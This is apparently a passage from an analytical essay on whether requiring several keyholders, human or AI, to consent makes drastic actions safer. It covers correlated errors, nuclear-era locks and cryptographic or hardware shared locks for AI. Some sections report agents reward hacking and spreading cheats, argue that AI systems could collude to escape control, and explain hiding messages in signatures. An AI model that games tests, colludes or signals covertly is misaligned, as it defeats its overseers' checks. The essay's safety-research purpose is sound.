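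The historical record does not settle the matter. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) covers how every president from Truman to Biden dealt with sole authority. Most were horrified by the plans for total nuclear war. They made nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out, and they consulted advisers without always taking their advice. Sometimes the generals wanted to go further than the president did. Under a consent rule, a second official as aggressive as those generals would not have made things worse, because that official could only have agreed to an order the president had already given. But the record covers only fourteen presidents, and none has ordered a nuclear strike since Nagasaki, so it does not show what the people around a president determined to order one would do.

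The debate revived in 2026 during the American war with Iran. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that President Trump had many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise nuclear decision. It appealed to senior officials as well as to Congress, although those officials still had no formal power to withhold consent. By early November, more than 200 organizations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

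## Whether another keyholder adds safety

Proposals to require a second official's consent rest on the assumption that two people are much less likely than one to approve a wrongful strike. The same assumption underlies two-officer crews and second launch votes, and it would underlie a rule that several AI systems must agree before anyone takes a drastic protective action. The assumption is weaker if the keyholders (the people, governments or AI systems whose consent an action needs) tend to err at the same time.

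### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each keyholder wrongly consents in one case out of 100. If keyholders fail independently, so that one's mistake makes another's no more likely, two will both wrongly consent in one case out of 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). A third independent keyholder would reduce this to one in a million.

If a tenth of each keyholder's failures are common-cause failures, such as being fooled by a forged message good enough to fool anyone, these alone produce a joint failure with probability 0.001. The two keyholders' other failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, almost eleven times the figure for independent keyholders. A third keyholder lowers the total only to about 0.00100, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.001.

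In general, if *n* keyholders must all consent, each wrongly consents with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of these failures has a shared cause, the probability that all of them fail together is

$$P_n = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)\,p\right)^n$$

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. It assumes that all keyholders are equally fallible, that the shared cause affects either all of them or none, that their other failures are independent, and that one keyholder's mistake never leads another to make the same mistake. It also ignores the very small chance that both kinds of failure happen at once. Most of these assumptions don't hold for real keyholders, but the formula is still a good guide to which improvements would help most. Halving the shared fraction, from a tenth to a twentieth, would cut the joint probability for two keyholders to about 0.00059, a far larger reduction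 than adding a third keyholder would bring.

The Fletcher committee doubted two-officer crews in 1961 because the officers' failures might not be independent. It had no systematic data, but it called the assumption of independence "not appropriate when considering the actions of people in similar environments". Two launch officers could easily share more than a tenth of their failures.

### Sagan on redundancy

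After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

An added component can fail for the same reason as the others, or cause them to fail. With guards, the worst case is an insider who helps the thieves. If one guard in a thousand were disloyal, a force of ten would include a traitor about 1 percent of the time, and a force of a hundred almost 10 percent of the time. Sagan also expected shirking, because people check less carefully when they think somebody else will catch the mistake. The Air Force's missile developers had raised this objection to posting officers at the silos. Finally, people who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. The Strategic Air Command deliberately made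 such a trade in 1977, when it let missile officers sleep on duty because a coded lock now protected the missiles.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system as guards were added. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared failures. Because the simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, it is better evidence that the mechanisms could occur than that they are common.

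The insider problem is less serious for keyholders than for guards, who can steal a bomb if they are disloyal. A disloyal keyholder who can only give or withhold consent cannot launch anything alone. The risk is greater if the job also gives access to codes or equipment, as maintenance work did at the Minuteman silos.

Shirking and overconfidence matter more for keyholders. By the formula, if a tenth of failures are shared, two keyholders would each have to be about six and a half times as careless as a lone one for the second to add no safety. But a third keyholder would add no safety if adding one made all three just 8 percent more careless. Sagan's argument is therefore weak against having a second keyholder but quite strong against having a third of the same kind.

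### A false attack on several screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same information appeared at Strategic Air Command headquarters and the Pentagon's command center, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

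Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. The aide called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates's account is secondhand, and the Archive, not Gates, connects it with this alarm.

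Software that simulated an attack, for a test of NORAD's computers, somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Press reports blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes, and that NORAD concluded that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data appeared. A president deciding whether to launch on warning might have less than ten minutes.

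Three command posts saw the attack, but they all relied on the same display and so had only one piece of evidence. If each post had held a key, careful and honest officers at all three could have confirmed one another's mistake. The satellites and radars exposed the error because their readings did not come from the simulation.

In June 1980, the sensors again exposed a false alarm. NORAD's routine messages normally reported "000" missiles, but a computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders saw that the sensors showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, which did not fail again when tested. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, warned Carter that some unrelated fault might cause another false alert, but trusted the people reading the data to prevent anything irreversible. Sagan was less confident, noting that the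 outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been more tense. During a missile test, even a separate sensor might have seemed to support the false report.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. A computer would run them all and take the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this theory in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

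Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and the researchers answered questions only by email. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran every version on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been tested on several million.

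Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. The students had not copied one another. When the researchers asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers, which suggests that the shared cause lay in the problem itself.

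Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did. The experiment did use students writing a fairly short program rather than professional teams. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

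Separate versions can still be useful. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Such a system catches any error that only one program makes, and it responds safely. But it misses an error that both programs share, because it treats their agreement as proof that they are correct.

Proving that keyholders are independent enough is also very hard. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail. To be reasonably sure that two programs fail together less than once in a million cases, an engineer would need about three million realistic tests without a joint failure. Nobody has that many realistic cases of an impending catastrophe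 on which to test keyholders.

### The same question for AI

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied Knight and Leveson's question using large language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five programming languages. Solutions that passed a few basic tests were fully correct 88 percent of the time. A majority vote among five solutions raised this to 91 percent, a gain only 44 percent as large as independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. Rewording the request, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

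The twelve were mostly small or older models, but the problem does not seem to go away as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had been guessing. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

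*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend using a measure that subtracts chance agreement between models. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. When models graded other models' answers, they favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. A keyholder with this bias would be most lenient toward requests from systems that make the kinds of mistakes it makes.

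More recent models' errors are also strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers to various prompts. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err on the same questions. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a lower correlation of 0.42 on the same questions, so choosing models from different companies did not make the errors more independent in this comparison.

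These correlations can be applied to the opening example. If two keyholders each fail with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they fail together with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The case in which a tenth of failures had a shared cause corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. At a correlation of 0.56, the joint probability is about 0.0056, compared with 0.01 for a single keyholder, so the second keyholder would remove less than half of the risk. This assumes that a correlation measured on everyday questions also holds for rare, serious errors, where it could be lower or higher.

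Adding more models of the same kind helps very little. A standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), gives the number of independent judges that would supply as much information as *n* judges with correlation *ρ*. For the three leading models, whose correlation is 0.56, the result is 1.4. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent members at a correlation of 0.1, and a committee of any size is equivalent to fewer than two at 0.56.

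Hossain and colleagues found more independence when they paired the leading models with much smaller ones that anyone can download, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone. If every keyholder must consent, adding a weaker but different model might still catch an error that the stronger ones share, but it would also cause many more wrongful refusals.

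### When everyone agrees

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these failures could be errors in the answer key, which would look the same as a mistake that every model made. Still, testing keyholders two at a time might miss a situation in which all of them would fail.

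The voting rule also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 percent of legal questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, on average, so they outvoted the ones that were right. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so requiring all fifteen to agree would have stopped nearly every error, but it would also have blocked many correct answers.

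Unanimity is not always strong evidence, however. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that correlated errors always raise the chance that a committee unanimously approves something bad. It also shows that if members' votes are more correlated in bad cases than in good ones, unanimous approval can be a warning sign. For instance, a skillful forgery might convince every system, while the messy evidence of a real emergency leaves some in doubt.

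### Copies, similar models and models built apart

Li and Hai's data, 174,384 votes by 28 models on four kinds of checking task, also show that the correlation between keyholders depends heavily on where they come from. When they asked one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, the typical correlation was practically 1, and taking the majority of three answers barely reduced losses. Models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for small models that estimated unknown quantities. The table compares copies of one model, different models with similar training, and systems built separately. The studies measured correlation in different ways, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

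| Keyholders | What they have in common | Evidence on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Everything except chance and the information each one receives | Typical correlation near 1 (Li and Hai); 0.91 for small models making estimates |
| Different models with similar training | Much of the training text, the methods and the tests | 0.56 for three leading models (Hossain and colleagues); about 0.6 across families (Li and Hai) |
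| Systems built apart, from different data and by different methods | The task and whatever makes it hard | No comparable figure for AI; separately written programs still failed together (Knight and Leveson) |

Giving copies of a model different names or instructions does not make their errors less correlated, and buying models from several companies may not help much either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common models or imitate one another's outputs, and use the same tests to judge their progress. It recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a company updates a model. It also notes that models checking work against a specification cannot tell whether the specification itself is wrong, so they would miss a false premise in their shared instructions however varied they were.

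*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the voting power could back the same wrong answer, which is a more direct test than counting companies. The owner of a shared lock needs to know something similar.

### How cheating spread among agents

All these calculations assume that one keyholder's failure does not cause another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this assumption among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models.

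The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. They could honestly submit a correct program anyway or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated. The record had shown them a method that worked, even though it was marked as rejected.

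The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, with 39 percent cheating.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and put one agent that always cheated in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. But cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

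Warnings from honest agents also spread, and they reduced cheating. In one test, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent still cheated. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be rash to rank companies on this result.

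Passing a bad test is much less serious than approving a catastrophic action, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But if agents influence one another this strongly, how often they fail alone is a poor guide to how often they will fail together. A keyholder who sees that the others have consented may treat that as permission. Hiding the earlier votes would prevent this, but hiding all messages would also block the warnings.

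### Whether capable systems would collude

A more serious worry than agents copying a teammate's trick is that capable AI systems with their own aims would deliberately conspire against the people overseeing them. If they did, adding more of them as keyholders would add no safety, because the new keyholders would join the conspiracy.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later essays that people can prevent AI systems from colluding. He argues that they can get reliable answers even from very capable systems they do not trust by putting the same question to several and comparing the results. To collude, the systems must recognize a common interest, agree on a false answer and rely on one another to stick to it. Designers can make each of these harder by using systems that differ in training, knowledge and goals, giving them separate tasks with no shared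 memory, and rewarding one for exposing another's errors. Collusion among varied systems would be fragile because any one of them could reveal it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that sufficiently capable systems could predict one another's behavior by reasoning about each other's code, and could then make bargains they trust without any human noticing. Two systems with quite different goals might each do better by helping the other escape control and dividing the gains than by reporting the other for a small reward. The difference in their goals would then affect only the terms of the bargain.

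Two recent incidents bear on whether another keyholder adds safety, though neither settles it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the first, in which a hundred agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared their accepted work in a common library. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. Its fake proofs entered the library automatically, and other agents learned the trick from them. According to tbreak, a technology site, the swarm cleared its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents resisted by checking the fakes, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part, but they failed to stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce anything.

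Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also discusses a less encouraging incident, in which a group of OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways of cheating at a task. It reports no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the cheating. The foundation suggests this is because an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. Honest agents may never have seen it.

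In both cases, the agents passed on a shortcut that helped each with its assigned task. This falls short of a bargain between systems with different long-term goals, so the incidents support the worry about contagion more than Yudkowsky's argument. They also support part of Drexler's argument, since many agents in the DeepMind swarm spoke up against the others. The measurements of shared errors count against Drexler's remedy, because the variety it needs seems to be shrinking as models improve. Shared mistakes on test questions don't prove shared goals, but copies of one model may not need to bargain if each can expect the others to reach the same decision.

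How much safety another keyholder adds also depends on whether its objection can block the action. Under majority rule, conspirators need to win over only a majority of the keyholders, but if every keyholder must consent, a single honest refusal stops the action. In the DeepMind swarm, about a quarter of the agents objected and the fake proofs went through anyway. Any one of those objectors could have kept the fakes out if the library had required every agent's consent before accepting a proof.

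## Locks that several AI systems would have to open together

A rule requiring every agent's consent would have protected the DeepMind library only if proofs had no other way in. Otherwise, the rule relies on agents choosing to follow it, and any of them can break it, as the duty officers Ellsberg met in the Pacific broke a similar rule. A permissive action link does not rely on that choice, because the weapon's arming circuit runs through the lock.

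*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents in government and finance. An agent can plan freely, but it needs cryptographic authorization to run any security-critical step. The design is meant to stop a compromised agent from taking such a step without authorization, not to prevent the compromise itself. An agreement rule for AI systems needs the same property, since it has to hold even when one of the systems tries to break it.

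### Where a lock could go

PAL designers had an easy case because a nuclear weapon is one object with one arming circuit. Protective actions, such as shutting down a laboratory or data center by force, are much more varied, and only some of the ways to carry them out pass through a point where a lock could be installed.

Computing hardware comes closest to this kind of lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Everything that entered or left the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could block a computation that lacked the required approvals. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the device's secret keys and could also ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

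*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a lock that depends on a single processor fails if that processor is defeated. An alternative design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off some essential part of it. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of a leading chip. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they would be physically exposed, whereas engineers can put a strong enclosure around a single processor.

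Either device would control computation but not what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip cannot detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The lock would also have no effect on chips that lack it, and a state with its own chip factories could go back to making unlocked ones.

Software actions also have a natural checkpoint, because an AI agent usually acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function, such as one that transfers money or deletes a file. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes authorizing each call before it runs, and cites a survey that found no standard way of doing so. It also describes a test in which six agents worked for 14 days with broad access to computers. The agents gave away social security numbers when someone changed a single verb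 in the request, and they obeyed people who had no authority over them.

A checkpoint of this sort fails if the agent can reach the same service with a copied password. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today typically hold credentials that they can copy and that give far more access than one task requires. It proposes keeping the keys in hardware and requiring a person to sign a limited mandate for the agent. The service would still have to refuse every older kind of credential.

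Physical equipment can have a lock in its controller, but other equipment without the lock can often do the same job. Requiring three approvals before a robot opens a data center's circuit breaker does not stop someone from cutting the power line outside.

Persuasion does not pass through any single point where designers could place a lock. An AI system that convinced an official to close a laboratory would not need another system's approval, because the official already has the authority and staff to close it. Designers could put a lock on an agent's email account, but many AI systems do most of their work by talking to people, and no device can reliably tell an honest warning from a manipulative one. The best available protection is probably to lock the equipment the official would use, so that people also need several approvals to operate it.

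| Means of action | Where a lock could go | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Large computations | A sealed processor between the chip and everything else | Chips without the lock; harmful use of permitted results |
| Software | The point where a tool or service receives an agent's request | Copied credentials; tools that skip the check |
| Physical equipment | The controller of a robot, door or power switch | Other equipment that does the same job |
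| Persuasion | None | People who act on their own authority |

### Sharing a secret among three keyholders

Where a lock is possible, it needs a key that no AI system can use alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves this problem, starting from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, each group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Secret sharing replaces each scientist's keys with one number.

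A smaller case shows how it works. Suppose a device opens when it receives the secret number 7, and any two of three AI systems should be able to open it together. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so that 13 becomes 2 and −4 becomes 7. A dealer picks a random slope, in this case 3, and hides the secret in the line

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

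The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. System A receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 10. System B receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 13 and so becomes 2. System C receives the value at *x* = 3, which is 16 and so becomes 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two systems can work back to the secret:

- A and B see the value go from 10 to 2 in one step. The change is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7.
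- B and C see it go from 2 to 5, a change of 3. Two steps back from B's point give 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7.
- A and C see it go from 10 to 5 in two steps. The change is −5, or 6 modulo 11, which is 3 per step. One step back from A's point again gives 7.

One system alone learns nothing about the secret from its share. A's share would fit a line with slope 10 if the secret were 0, and a line with slope 9 if it were 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. Real implementations use the same arithmetic with enormous numbers. To require three keyholders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

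The number of shares required sets the balance between positive and negative control. If any two of three shares can open the device, it still opens when one system is out of action, and a thief who steals one share gains nothing. Requiring all three would protect against the theft of two shares, but one broken system could then keep the device shut forever.

Nuclear command helped inspire this mathematics. *Nuclear Command and Control* traces the interest to the fear, from the late 1970s, of a Soviet strike on American leaders. In a crisis, a backup system could let combinations of officials or commanders unlock weapons. Some keyholders could count more than others. In the book's example, a weapon could be armed by two cabinet ministers, by three generals, or by one minister and two generals. A designer could similarly give human officials more weight than AI systems. The book also warns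 that a commander's death should not leave a deputy holding two shares. A backup AI system that takes over from a failed one could create the same problem.

### Signing without assembling the key

Secret sharing has a weakness if keyholders need to use the lock more than once. After A and B submit their shares, the computer that combines them has the secret, 7, and can open the device by itself from then on.

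A threshold signature avoids this. The lock holds only a public number, which it uses to check signatures. Each keyholder uses its share of the secret to compute a partial signature on one specific message, and enough partial signatures combine into a complete one without anyone ever assembling the secret.

The earlier numbers roughly show how this is possible. The secret is the line's value at 0, which is always twice A's share minus B's share. Here that is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which becomes 7. Suppose the number 4 stands for a particular order, and a valid signature is the secret times the order, 7 × 4 = 28, which becomes 6. A computes 10 × 4 = 40, which becomes 7, and B computes 2 × 4 = 8. Anyone can then combine the results as 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, the correct signature, without calculating the secret. This toy version isn't secure, because dividing the signature by 4 gives the secret back. Real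 schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse.

Because the signature covers one message, the keyholders can limit what they approve. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, would tie each high-risk approval to a specific robot, a version of its mission, a permitted action and an expiry time. This improves on a PAL code, which leaves whoever has the weapon free to use it once the lock is open.

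Alternatively, each keyholder can sign separately with its own key, and the lock can count the signatures. *AuthGuard-R* notes that this takes more checking but avoids the complicated joint procedure and extra setup of a threshold signature. With three keyholders the checking is trivial, and separate signatures leave a clear record of who approved. Threshold signatures are much better than a reassembled secret for repeated use, but not always better than counting separate signatures.

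Neither method determines who controls an AI system's key. A model is a large file that runs on somebody's computers, and the key sits on those computers or in a device attached to them. If one company runs all three systems, an administrator with access to all three keys can approve anything. In the first version of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what people have authorized agents to do, the organization that issues the authorization signs every later step with its own key, so three signatures would represent one keyholder. Each signature proves that the issuer recorded a step, but not that a particular agent took it.

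### A start switch for training runs

The best-known proposal for a shared lock on AI concerns the training of new models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest modifying AI chips so that they begin a very large job only after every required party has signed it. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it.

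They cite PALs as a precedent, saying they "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a nuclear weapon. That requirement comes mainly from the two-person rule and from split codes, as in Agnew's demonstration lock, rather than from the PAL itself. A government that copied the PAL alone would get chips that anyone with the code could unlock. Wohlstetter's suggestion of a separate code for the host country is a closer precedent.

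The mistake does not undermine the proposal, because the signatures would supply the shared control that a PAL lacks. The proposal's harder problems are political. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a veto spreads power by stopping anyone from acting alone, but also gives every holder great power to block progress. The holders would need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but companies and governments have good reasons to keep the details secret. A zero-knowledge proof might help, because it shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. However, it only works for claims that can be stated precisely, and no one can yet state precisely what makes a training run safe.

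*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Such comparisons often go wrong when they treat a nuclear institution as a template. Software is easier to copy and harder to detect than uranium, which inspectors can count and weigh. States controlled nuclear technology from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI, and governments disagree about its dangers. Nuclear history is also a single case, and nobody can rerun it to see which safeguards mattered. Hatz still finds the comparison useful for showing what is unlikely to work and for making ambitious proposals thinkable. A comparison can also fail for a simpler reason, as the PAL example does, by getting the nuclear history wrong.

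### Proposals and tests since 2024

The hardware for multiparty control still does not exist. Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, returned to the idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), as a feature that states might require in the most advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" built from chip registries, licenses and limits on computation, but acknowledges that the hardware parts were not ready. In April 2026 Ansari rated multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and found no prototype. Nobody had settled who should choose the signatories, how to manage their keys or what should happen if one did not answer. Ansari compares the idea to a two-person rule, which is a more accurate comparison than a PAL.

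Offline licensing is the nearest hardware equivalent of a PAL. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license that would act as a temporary password, unlocking a set amount of a chip's work. After doing that work, the chip would shut down or slow down until its operator obtained another license. As with a PAL, whoever issued the passwords would have control.

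An expiring license also means that a veto causes a shutdown instead of preventing one. If three AI systems must all sign to keep a data center running, any one of them can shut it down by not signing. For a shutdown to need agreement, the chips must keep running until enough keyholders sign an order to stop. Ansari found that proposals to divide the power to disable chips among several countries existed only in outline.

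*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines the same difficulty for an agreement among states. In its basic scheme, manufacturers build the approving states' public keys into each chip, and every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. But if the approvers cannot agree on new rules before the old ones expire, every chip locks. An approver that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

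The proposed remedy is to let a majority extend the existing rules. But with three approvers, any two could refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough, a state could approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Minuteman's designers faced a similar choice when they let a crew delay a launch but not forbid it. The 2025 analysis also considers accepting the veto, so that AI development would continue only while every major state consented.

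*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested software for shared control over orders that halt AI agents. Three keyholders signed orders under rules that required one, two or three signatures, with 1,000 orders in each of seven scenarios. The scenarios included too few signatures, a forged signature and an attempt to count one keyholder's signature twice. Orders with enough valid signatures passed, and the system caught the double counting. The test shows that the software could count signatures correctly, which is necessary but not the hard part of shared control. It does not show that the keyholders would judge well or that an agent could not avoid the halt.

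*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes permission systems for AI agents as still at an early stage. It notes that agents may exist only briefly, which makes it hard to give them lasting identities, and that their failures may be correlated. It suggests letting an agent proceed provisionally and undo its work if permission does not come. This could save a lot of waiting on ordinary tasks, but it would not work for actions that cannot be undone.

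### Installing, inspecting and maintaining the lock

According to Blair, Strategic Air Command installed the Minuteman locks meant to restrain its own crews, then left the codes set to all zeros. An AI company that put a shared lock on its own data centers would also have a reason to weaken it, because every delayed approval would cost the company money.

A different problem arises when a rival installs the lock, because the country using it may fear a hidden kill switch, as Pakistan did. Hatz cites Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. Hatz thinks this finding bears on whether countries could share "Permissive Action Links for AI".

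Designers of nuclear treaty monitoring found a partial answer. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes sealed seismic sensors that one country would place at another's test site to detect forbidden explosions. Each sensor generated its signing key only after both sides had sealed the package, so neither could have copied the key beforehand. To guard against hidden functions, one side would build several devices and the other would take some apart before accepting the rest. Petrie and colleagues want similar precautions for AI chips, including published designs, a monitored supply chain and destructive examination of samples. Taking samples apart works well for finding a flaw present in every device, but it could easily miss a few altered ones.

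Digital signatures can also hide messages. American cryptographers discovered this while planning a sensor that would report only whether a silo held a missile. Ten bits hidden in each signature would have been enough to reveal which of 1,000 silos the sensor was in. AI keyholders that must decide separately could use their signatures to pass messages in the same way. A signature method that leaves the signer no random choices removes this particular channel.

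A well-built shared lock can still be set badly, so an inspector would need to see how many signatures it requires, which keys it accepts and what emergency exceptions it allows. A lock that accepts one signature out of three looks the same from outside as one that requires two, much as the zeroed Minuteman panels looked like working locks. Chips can report their own settings in signed messages, but Ansari found that the existing technology did not yet cover jobs spread across many AI chips, which include all the largest training runs. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protected areas in ordinary processors. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for locks that reveal tampering rather than ones that nobody can defeat. That standard is enough only if someone checks the evidence and can respond in time.

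Maintenance may be the most serious weakness because, as at the Minuteman silos, it requires legitimate access to the inside of the system. On modern nuclear weapons, technicians need a separate code to switch off the tamper protection before working on them. The equivalent danger for an AI lock is a software update, because whoever can sign one can change the number of approvals required or add a new key. Updates therefore need at least as many signatures as the actions the lock controls. Companies also replace their models often, and each new model that takes over as a keyholder must be issued a key. If one administrator can do this alone, that administrator can also issue enough keys to form a majority.

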